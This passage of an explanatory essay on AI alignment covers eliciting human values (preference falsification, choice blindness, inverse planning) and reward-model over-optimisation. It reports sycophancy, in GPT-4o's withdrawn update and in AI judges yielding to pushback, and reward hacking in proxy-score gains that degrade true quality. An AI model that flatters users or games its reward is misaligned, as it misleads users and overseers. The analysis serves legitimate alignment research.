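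Jain and colleagues also compared different kinds of help on the 280 hard sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence, they did much better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. When they saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. Showing them an argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", as in a short debate, made no significant difference.

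The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the crowdworkers had more practice and individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. Evidence from the AI no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing them its reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores together made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, since some of the people who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, crowdworkers and the AI together reached 90.3% without any such help.

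Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, got less encouraging results with GPT-4. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always right. Everyone could discuss the questions with GPT-4, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments did not help overall, though they did when GPT-4's own answer was wrong. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's longer answers online, some with its guidance. Both groups became more confident in its answers afterwards, even the wrong ones.

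Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. The original success may have come partly from people using their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy can raise scores, but it doesn't help people catch the model's mistakes, and it stops being useful once the model can correctly answer every question that the people can.

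GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably give better evidence and more persuasive wrong answers. Both papers also used questions whose answers someone could find, but a judge who reads a chatbot's advice about a failing marriage can't look up what happened to the couple.

### Describing the facts, or predicting an informed verdict

Judges can evaluate facts they could never discover. Someone who reads "the army killed forty thousand villagers, and no newspaper ever reported it" can say that this is terrible. Delphi's judges also worked from descriptions that they took to be true. A predictor trained on such verdicts could learn how people value the facts themselves, and developers could use another system to supply the facts of a real case. But that system might leave the killings out of its description, as Wentworth's AI left the graves out of its pictures.

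Words have another advantage over rankings. A commenter argued that what it takes to point a learner at human values depends on the learner, and gave the example of four imaginary aliens. The first already obeys any command it understands, so a precise English phrase is enough. The second learns from rewards and needs a few labelled examples. The third would need surgery on the right neurons, which people would first have to find, and the fourth would change only after thousands of years of selective breeding.

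Wentworth replied that all four involve the same problem. The phrase has to cover everything the first alien wouldn't guess, and the examples have to reward the right thing in every respect that matters. Someone else asked whether the human brain's reward system is that precise when it gives people their values. If it isn't, the examples may not need to be as precise as Wentworth says. He answered that developers still need to know which values they are aiming for.

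The commenter is right that the learner makes a large difference. If the learner understands English and follows instructions, adding "whether or not anyone reports it" rules out the secret genocide, which no ranking of the pictures could do. A system trained to earn high rankings might understand the phrase just as well but have no reason to act on it.

A model that knows the facts could instead predict what a judge would say if she knew them too. To train it, developers need some cases where the judges were well informed. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full information, which take more work to collect, with many that are not. They also suggest letting judges question the system about what happened, though this depends on the system answering honestly, which is again the problem described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. *RLHS* (2025) argues that similar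 failures arise when people have to guess what an AI's advice will lead to, and proposes having them judge the advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, which has to be accurate for this to work.

Real hindsight is slower but safer. Our chatbot company could phone 500 users after a year, ask how things turned out, and give the judges both the conversation and the outcome. It could then train a predictor to estimate such informed verdicts from new conversations alone. The judges would learn about a woman who lost her savings after following the chatbot's advice, but they would be less likely to learn about a man who stopped seeing his friends and never connected this with the chatbot.

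## What people say and what they want

A judge who knows every relevant fact can still give a verdict that differs from what she wants. Suppose our chatbot company shows its judges a conversation in which a man asks how to get out of looking after his elderly father. One judge has wished for years that she could do the same, but she may still mark down an answer that helps him because she knows what a good daughter is supposed to say.

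Taylor's objection to predicting judgements, in *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, and the discussion that followed it, rests on cases like this. It has three premises:

1. What people say about their values depends partly on what it is acceptable to say.
2. The motives that drive their actions are harder to fake, so social pressure distorts them less.
3. People who act on those motives wouldn't want a system that optimises for human approval to control the future.

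If all of these are true, a model could predict judgements perfectly and still be a poor guide to what people want. Taylor adds that motives matter most when people can get round the rules. Two employees who behave identically while their boss is watching may behave very differently once they own the company.

### What it is acceptable to say

The economist Timur Kuran wrote the standard book on preference falsification, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions. A person's public preference is the one he conveys to others, and his private preference is the one he would express without social pressure. He falsifies his preference when he chooses a public preference that differs from his private one. The political philosopher Lomasky, who reviewed the book, praises its explanations of why communist governments in Eastern Europe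 fell so suddenly, why caste has lasted for centuries in India, and why so few Americans spoke out against affirmative action.

Public opinion can change abruptly when people wait for others to speak first. Suppose ten colleagues all dislike their manager, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. The boldest needs nobody to go first, the next needs one person, the next needs two, and so on, so all ten end up complaining. Now suppose the second-boldest needs two people instead of one. Then only the boldest complains. A survey would find that 100% of the office dislikes the manager in the first case and 10% in the second, although everyone's private opinion is the same. A predictor trained on the second office would be accurate until one more person complained, after which everyone else would too.

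Historical cases can't tell developers how large the gap is in their own data. Survey researchers estimate it with list experiments. Suppose they want to know how many people would object to a mental health clinic on their street. They show one group four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with, not which. They show a second group the same four statements plus one objecting to the clinic. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the extra 0.3 must come from the added statement, so about 30% of people agree with it. The researchers then ask a third group directly, and 18% say that they would object. (These figures are invented to illustrate the method.)

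If nobody falsely claims to object, 12 of every 30 people who hold the view deny it. A predictor trained on the direct answers predicts that 18% of people would object. It also does well on held-out answers, since these contain the same denials. Collecting ten times as many answers only brings its estimate closer to 18%.

List experiments are expensive and imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, and counts that typically differ from the average by about 1, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so if the estimate is 30%, the true figure could be from 21% to 39%. They also give a figure only for the whole group, so developers would learn that their dataset contains denials but not which answers to correct.

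Raters probably give their real opinions in much of a preference dataset. Someone comparing two explanations of a tax form, for example, has little reason to lie about which is clearer. Raters have more reason to lie when their choice reveals something about them, as with questions about religion, immigration or ageing parents. Paid raters may also pick the answer they think the company wants, because they hope to be hired again.

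Where judges feel pressure to hide their preferences, it distorts the result more than carelessness does. Suppose 60% of judges privately prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of all judges click the wrong button by accident, A still wins with 56% of the votes. But if a fifth of A's supporters vote for B because A is embarrassing to endorse, A loses with 48%.

The premise that people say what is acceptable is true, at least on sensitive subjects, and Kuran's work is a good reason to ask them more discreetly. But he defines even a private preference as something a person would say, so his work doesn't show whether people's most private answers would match what they do.

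### Imagined choices and real ones

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, tested this with money and electric shocks. They gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could spend up to £1 to weaken a shock that another person was about to receive, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, participants could multiply whatever they had kept by a random number up to ten, so they could take home as much as £200. They had met the other person and felt a mild shock themselves, and they watched the person's hand react on video. The other person was working with the researchers, who had recorded the videos beforehand.

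Another 26 people read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

| | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount kept, out of £20 | £1.53 | £12.52 |
| People who kept any money | 7% | 100% |

The two versions also differed in format, and the groups were small. In the written version, people answered a single question about whether to spend the £20 or keep it. In the real one, they could compromise 20 times, which may help explain why everyone kept something. But the format seems unlikely to account for an eightfold difference in the average.

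Social pressure doesn't seem to explain it either. FeldmanHall and colleagues also asked 88 other people to predict how participants would behave, and 74% wrongly expected them to be kinder when the shocks were real. These people had little reason to flatter strangers. The participants who said they would give up the money may well have believed it. If they were mistaken about themselves, asking them in private wouldn't have helped.

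People's words and actions can also differ for reasons other than greed. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told people that five mice were about to get a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know that. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to decide against pressing the button as people with the cages in front of them. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas also didn't predict what they did with the mice. People who pressed the button arguably behaved better than those who said they wouldn't, so we can't assume that what people say is nobler than what they do.

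More detailed questions may narrow the gap. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gradually added context to the imagined case, and people's answers moved closer to what others had done for real. This is encouraging for developers, who can easily write longer descriptions. However, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* reports a case where realism didn't help. In a real game show, more people thought a player should press a button than thought an audience member should. When people imagined a similar game show, the difference was reversed. An imagined dilemma about a train matched the real game better. The paper suggests that real decisions put people in an emotional state they can't accurately imagine when they are calm.

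### Arguing for the opposite view

People can also lose track of their own judgements within minutes. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. They then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then a slip of paper had peeled off the form, and its removal reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor everyone's email now read out that he agreed they should.

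Participants noticed only 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. About 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many gave coherent arguments for the view they had just rejected. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had stronger views on the statement, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of statements they had given the most extreme rating. Those who described themselves as having strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice.

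Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the experiment that first found it. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time.

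Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. They objected only 9% of the time.

Their explanations suggest they remembered more than this figure implies. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation described the answer the person had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. In another 21%, it described the substituted answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Wu used AI models to sort the explanations, with some manual checks, so these percentages are approximate.

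The swap is weak evidence for Wu's conclusion that the preferences in such datasets depend on how researchers elicit them, though the conclusion may be true. In ordinary data collection, the company records the rater's click unaltered, and a rater could reliably click on the better answer and then forget which it was. The result is more worrying for projects such as CoVal that collect people's reasons, since people evidently give reasons for choices they never made. Wu's better evidence against the clicks themselves is that his participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

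Developers can't avoid social pressure by using AI judges either. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected him, as long as their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But when he stated their choice correctly and said that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Several of these models were already old, so current ones may give in less often.

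Choice blindness is a problem for both sides. Supporters need verdicts to reflect something stable, and the idea of preference falsification assumes that people are hiding a settled private view. Someone who will argue for email surveillance a few minutes after opposing it may not have a settled view. Wu cites studies in which people carried the swapped preference into later choices, and even into how they intended to vote.

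### Inferring goals from actions

If statements are this unreliable, developers could try to learn what people want from their actions instead. Taylor suggests this approach, called inverse planning, and refers to *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, in which the cognitive scientists Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe modelled how people guess someone's destination from their route.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

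P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely we thought the goal was before we saw him act.

Suppose a student says he goes to his department's evening lectures to learn. A free dinner follows each lecture. We partly believe him, so we start with an 80% probability that he comes for the lecture and 20% that he comes for the dinner. Whichever he comes for is worth 3 points to him, and the other is worth nothing. Sitting through the hour-long lecture subtracts 1 point either way.

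If he wants the lecture, arriving on time is worth 2 points and arriving for the end is worth 0. If he wants the dinner, arriving on time is worth 2 and arriving for the end is worth 3. If he chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, he arrives for the end 12% of the time when he wants the lecture and 73% of the time when he wants the dinner.

One evening he arrives late. We multiply 0.8 by 0.12 for the lecture, which gives about 0.10, and 0.2 by 0.73 for the dinner, which gives about 0.15. The probability that he comes for the dinner rises from 20% to 61%, then to 90% after a second late arrival and 98% after a third.

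This method is attractive because it counts his statement as evidence but lets a few evenings of behaviour outweigh it. He would also have to attend many lectures to mislead us. But people fake actions too. They laugh at their boss's jokes, attend parades for dictators and go to church for their mother's sake. Taylor says that motives are harder to fake than statements, but she means the motives themselves, and an observer sees only the actions. A purchase that nobody else will know about is probably better evidence of what someone wants than attendance at a parade.

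People also act on few of the things they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, a man who values his daughter's health presumably values clean water in the town where she lives, even if he has never done anything about it.

### Reversing the planner and the goal

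The calculation depended on our assumption about how the student chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person by a goal R and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all of his biases and mistakes. If π is his behaviour in every possible situation, then

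p(R) = π

An observer who knows how a person would act in every situation still has to work out both what the person wants and how they choose actions to get it. Any goal fits the person's behaviour, because there is always some way of choosing actions that would lead from that goal to that behaviour.

One rival is the explanation that also fitted the smoker's purchases, in which a man reliably does the opposite of what he prefers. Let −R be the opposite goal, which gives a low value to everything that R values highly. Let −p be a planner that treats any goal as if it were the opposite one. Give the reversed planner the reversed goal, and the two reversals cancel:

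(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The student's late arrivals therefore have at least three explanations:

| Explanation | Value of arriving late | Value of arriving on time | How he chooses | Chance he is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants the dinner | 3 | 2 | Usually takes the better option | 73% |
| He hates the dinner and likes sitting through the hour | −3 | −2 | Usually takes the worse option | 73% |
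| He wants the lecture | 0 | 2 | Tries to be on time, but misses the bus on 73% of evenings | 73% |

Each row predicts every late arrival equally well, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities, however many evenings we watch.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of rival explanations like these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both the planner and the goal adds only a few characters to the program, so a preference for simplicity can't rule out the explanation that the man hates the dinner.

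Some useless explanations are simpler still. One is that the student wants nothing and just arrives late. Another is that he chooses perfectly and values doing exactly what he does. Both require little more than a description of his behaviour. An acceptable explanation must also describe where people go wrong, which is complicated. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this added detail makes the sensible explanation longer than the useless ones, but they don't prove this conjecture.

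The consequences could be serious. One theorem implies that if the goal could be anything, then however an AI acts, there is some goal for which it does at least half as badly as possible.

Nobody would seriously think the man hates the dinner, but he might be missing the bus. In that case, an assistant should help him by sending a reminder an hour earlier. If he comes for the food, it should tell him what time dinner starts.

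Looking inside the person's head might settle some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that only four tens could beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which means that they show their cards and the better hand wins. She might want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by losing, having decided from his confidence that he must have the tens. These opposite goals lead to the same move. We could tell which goal she had if we could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards. Taylor's hope that neuroscience will reveal people's goals faces the same difficulty.

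### Where the assumptions come from

People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. They infer that people share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and an AI needs them too.

Developers could get some of them by asking people. The student could say whether he wishes he had caught the earlier bus, and his friends could say whether he is the type to come for the food. But this relies again on the stated judgements that inverse planning was supposed to replace. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such answers are unstable. People's descriptions of their own values change with the order of the questions, and in one experiment some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other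 one.

This seems less damaging than it sounds, because the assumptions can be ordinary. For example, most people would agree that those who miss buses usually wanted to catch them, and nobody has much reason to lie about it. A system that learned only assumptions like these from what people say, and the rest from their behaviour, would be less exposed to social pressure than one that learned everything from verdicts on controversial subjects. A language model has probably learned many of these assumptions already, since novelists and journalists constantly attribute people's behaviour to greed, absent-mindedness or bad luck, although those explanations are also things people have said.

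### Which should win

Even if developers could infer people's motives perfectly, people might not want an AI to act on them. The Cambridge participants kept an average of £12.52 while someone else appeared to suffer for it, but few of them would want a hospital to treat that amount as the value they place on a stranger's pain. The people who only imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53. They were wrong about how they would act, though their answer may still describe the choice they would endorse.

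Taylor sides with the motives, but she also says that some changes in values over the centuries may not be worth undoing, such as people coming to care more about those far away than they naturally would. This is a large concession, because if we keep that concern and discard other things society has taught us, we are using some standard other than the strength of our natural motives. That standard looks a lot like a considered judgement.

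One commenter on her essay goes further and says that human values are mostly linguistic constructs, so there is no hidden utility function to recover. This is hard to believe about hunger or pain, but more plausible about justice, which people learn and argue about mainly in words.

People's approval seems to be the wrong target for an AI, but that doesn't establish that their motives are a better one. A woman who wants her son to be safe wouldn't trust the future to a machine designed only to get her to say that he was. She also wouldn't trust it to one that inferred her priorities from how much time she spends reading about celebrity divorces. Her words and habits are both evidence of what she wants, but either can mislead.

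If people hide their views, developers should try to get more honest answers. An old survey technique called randomised response does this by giving people privacy. Suppose a survey asks people whether they object to a clinic. Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes on heads whatever they think, and answers honestly on tails. If 30% object, then 50% + 15% = 65% will say yes, and nobody can tell from a person's yes what she really thinks. A predictor trained on these answers will give 65%, which the developers can double and subtract 100 from to get back to 30%. They need about four times as many answers for the same precision, and the method fails if people don't trust the coin toss to protect their privacy.

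Developers could also give judges a stake in their answers by letting them ask about their own problems, so that they are affected by the advice they choose. Developers can't do this for every question, especially questions about harm to other people, but it would discourage judges from choosing answers just to look good.

More time to think might help too. Wu suggests asking judges to state their criteria before they choose, or checking whether their choices are consistent with one another, though he tested neither. People who think aloud in a group may change what they say because others are listening.

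A language model could also help. As the smoker's case suggested, its training text contains confessions and accounts of broken promises as well as moral judgements, so it may be able to predict both what people say and what they do. Developers can ask it for both predictions. If it predicts that people would condemn an answer in public but follow it in private, developers know to ask about that case more carefully.

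However, text has its own distortions. People who confess are still writing for readers, and most of those who guessed how the Cambridge participants would behave were wrong. A model that learned about human nature from such people might make the same mistake. Developers could check by having it predict the results of experiments that weren't in its training data, in which researchers recorded both what people said and what they did.

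## Letting the predictor guide a system's actions

Once our chatbot company has a predictor it trusts, it can use the predictor's scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers to a question and the user sees only the one that scores highest. In reinforcement learning, engineers adjust the chatbot's weights to make it more likely to write high-scoring answers.

Both methods use the score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company really wants. Both favour answers with extremely high scores, which can be either very good or badly overrated. If the company selects hard enough for high scores, the quality they stand for may stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation and often cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

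### The best of a thousand answers

Suppose that

score = value + error

and that value and error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Given two random answers, this predictor ranks the more valuable one higher 75% of the time.

The chatbot writes 1,000 answers. If the company could see each answer's value, it could pick the best one, with a value of about 3.2. Instead it picks the answer with the highest score, which is about 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so on average half of a high score is error, and the chosen answer has a value of about 2.3. That is still far better than a random answer, whose average value is 0.

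*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule for errors of this kind. The share of a high score that reflects real value is the variance of value divided by the combined variance of value and error. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore always increases value, but by less than the scores suggest. With a million answers, the top score would be about 6.9 and the value of that answer about 3.4.

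The result is very different if a few errors are huge. Suppose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, are always at least 1 point in size, and exceed x points in size with probability 1/x². One error in 100 is larger than 10 points, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. Among 1,000 answers, the largest positive error is typically about 27 points. The values differ by only a few points, so the answer with that error is usually chosen, and the chosen answer's value averages only about 0.1. With a million answers, that average falls to about 0.004.

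Errors like these are heavy-tailed, which means extreme ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the errors are heavy-tailed and the values aren't, a system can reach arbitrarily high scores without being any more useful than it was at the start. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, stronger optimisation keeps increasing the value.

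Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, and a search for strings of text with extremely high scores found only modest scores. This is reassuring, but the tests covered only two small models and measured their scores, not their errors. They also doubt that real errors are independent of value.

### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

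A predictor can also fail without any huge errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot has only three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the chatbot writes it | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The predictor ranks A above B correctly, but it slightly overrates C, which has some feature that the predictor mistakes for quality. If we draw two different answers at random, the predictor ranks them correctly 92% of the time. We can calculate what happens as the company chooses from more and more answers:

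| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four answers, the chatbot has usually written A at least once and probably hasn't written C. With 100, it has almost certainly written C, so C is chosen. The scores the company sees keep rising as the number of answers grows, but the quality of the chosen answer falls well below that of one picked at random.

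Theorists describe the loss as regret, which is how much worse the results are than those of some better behaviour used for comparison. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how regret depends on the predictor's accuracy. Let ε² be the average squared error of its scores on the base model's ordinary answers. Let C measure how far the better behaviour departs from the base model. If that behaviour always gives an answer that the base model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. They proved that for any method of choosing answers, there are cases where

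regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

Suppose the predictor is exactly right about 99% of ordinary answers and off by one point on the rest. Then ε² is 0.01, but with C at 100 the regret can be at least 0.25 points, which is a quarter of the scale if quality runs from 0 to 1. The average error is small because the mistakes are rare among ordinary answers, but they matter because the system may seek out the answers the predictor gets wrong.

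Reinforcement learning changes the mix of answers even more directly. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that developers train a predictor on the old mix and then use it on the new one. In the standard theory, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(b × score), where b is larger the harder developers optimise. If b is 1, overrating an answer by five points makes it about 148 times more likely relative to the others. Testing the predictor on held-out judgements of the old answers therefore can't show how well it will do on the new mix.

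### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers usually can't fill in the quality column of the last table for a real chatbot, because they don't know the true quality of its answers. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models to predict those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and used the gold model to score the chatbot's answers.

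To measure how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the original probability of an answer x, P(x) is its new probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. For best-of-N sampling, KL is about ln N − 1, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives 5.9. If d is the square root of KL, the gold score followed these curves:

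- Best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly the damage builds up. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gain from best-of-N would peak at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain would be zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

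Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger chatbot didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers compared only two sizes, and neither chatbot could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the move to unfamiliar answers. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The chatbot then writes answers longer than any in the training data, and past some point the extra length no longer helps. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the fall, because with them the value keeps rising.

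Some developers skip the separate predictor and train the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for this method, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these curves too, and correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality.

The proxy score can also rise while the true score falls when rewards are based on written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for meeting rubrics for medical answers. On a different medical test, its true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then fell to about 28%, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

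The curve doesn't have to take this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that overrates every answer by the same amount, which doesn't change the answer it picks. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis in which quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours the answers that the predictor overrates.

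### A model that flattered its users

In those experiments, a model or a rubric stood in for people. OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

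A better predictor of the ratings wouldn't have solved this, because users were giving a thumbs-up to flattery. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out this second source of over-optimisation, the gap between people's labels and what they actually want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They treat their gold model as correct by definition, so their experiments show only how a proxy departs from that model.

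### What the remedies buy

The most common remedy is to limit how far the chatbot moves from the base model. Engineers either reduce the score by a penalty proportional to KL or stop training once KL reaches a limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early, keeping the chatbot at a safer point on the same curve without improving the curve. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A limit on KL therefore prevents some of the damage, but the chatbot misses some improvement if the developers set the limit too low.

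Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule for setting it. They argue that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on KL. If K is much smaller than ln M, the developers aren't using everything the data could tell them. If K is much larger, they risk optimising against the predictor's mistakes. A hundred times as much data adds only 4.6 to ln M, so it justifies only a modest increase in the limit.

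The researchers tested the part of the formula about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. But a simpler formula based on ln M without the square root did almost as well, and slightly better in two of the tests with noisy labels. The experiment therefore supports the claim that extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns more strongly than it supports the exact formula. The researchers also used the gold scores to find the best stopping point, which a real developer couldn't do.

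A KL limit also gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the base model writes an answer one time in a million, and the predictor overrates it by 1,000 points. A chatbot that gives this answer 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points. Its KL is only about 0.08, far less than the 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 answers. Kwa and colleagues' proof similarly relies on the fact that a small probability of an enormous score adds very little to the KL. They suggest capping the scores or making sure their distribution is light-tailed.

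Developers can reduce the errors themselves with an ensemble, in which they train several predictors and use the average score, or the lowest one if they want to be careful. In the first example, averaging five predictors with independent errors would raise the value of the best of 1,000 answers from 2.3 to about 3.0. If half the variance of each error were common to all five, the value would be only about 2.6. Predictors trained on the same verdicts will share the judges' mistakes, so all five would overrate flattery. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it.

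Developers can also give less credit to answers the predictor has had little chance to learn about. Huang and colleagues' method does this by discouraging choices that depart too far from the base model's usual answers. When they used an imperfect reward model to choose solutions to school maths problems, ordinary best-of-N became more accurate and then less accurate as N grew, while the accuracy of their method levelled off. The method can also discourage brilliant answers, because they may be as rare as bad answers that happen to score well.

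Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that ordinary best-of-N is better than this suggests. They note that, with a well-chosen N, it mostly did at least as well as the cautious method in practice. They also prefer to measure success by win rate, which is how often an answer beats one from the base model, and they prove that best-of-N is optimal by that measure when N is well chosen. Too large an N still causes over-optimisation, but they propose a simple variant that doesn't get worse as N grows.

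The win rate suits predictors trained on comparisons, since people's choices don't reveal a true numerical value. But it counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one equally, as one loss each, which is a serious weakness for a company worried about harm. For example, a chatbot would have a 99% win rate if it gave slightly better advice to 99 people and persuaded the hundredth to stop taking her insulin.

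The last remedy is to collect fresh judgements on the new answers and retrain the predictor. In the example with three answers, a few judgements of C would be enough to correct its score. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new predictor for each, adds

b × d × ln k

to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it can't continue for ever. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

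If new judgements are too expensive, developers can reweight the old ones so that comparisons resembling the new answers count for more. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes such a method. Reweighting can't help with an answer unlike anything in the dataset, so new judgements seem better where developers can afford them, though they correct only the mistakes that judges notice.

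### Whether a good model of values settles much

Alignment researchers have argued about whether a predictor's scores are good enough to optimise, and also about whether good scores would solve the harder part of the problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long argued that aligning advanced AI is very difficult. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett considers whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should have changed their minds after GPT-4, which seemed to follow instructions within sensible moral limits. Barnett stresses that he isn't claiming they thought AI systems wouldn't understand human values.

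His claim is about the difficulty of specifying a goal. If a language model can judge outcomes about as well as a person, developers can use it as a function that scores outcomes, and they no longer have to spell out everything people value. They can state the goal as "whatever this function scores highly", however complicated the function is. They would still have to get another AI to pursue that goal.

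MIRI's side replies that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. If an AI reasons badly about chemistry, its experiments fail, and the same flaw probably makes it worse at economics too. But an AI that doesn't care about human welfare can predict astronomy just as well as one that does. So a system can come to understand human values very well through general learning, but somebody has to deliberately give it the right preferences, and the more complicated the values are, the more ways there are to get them wrong.

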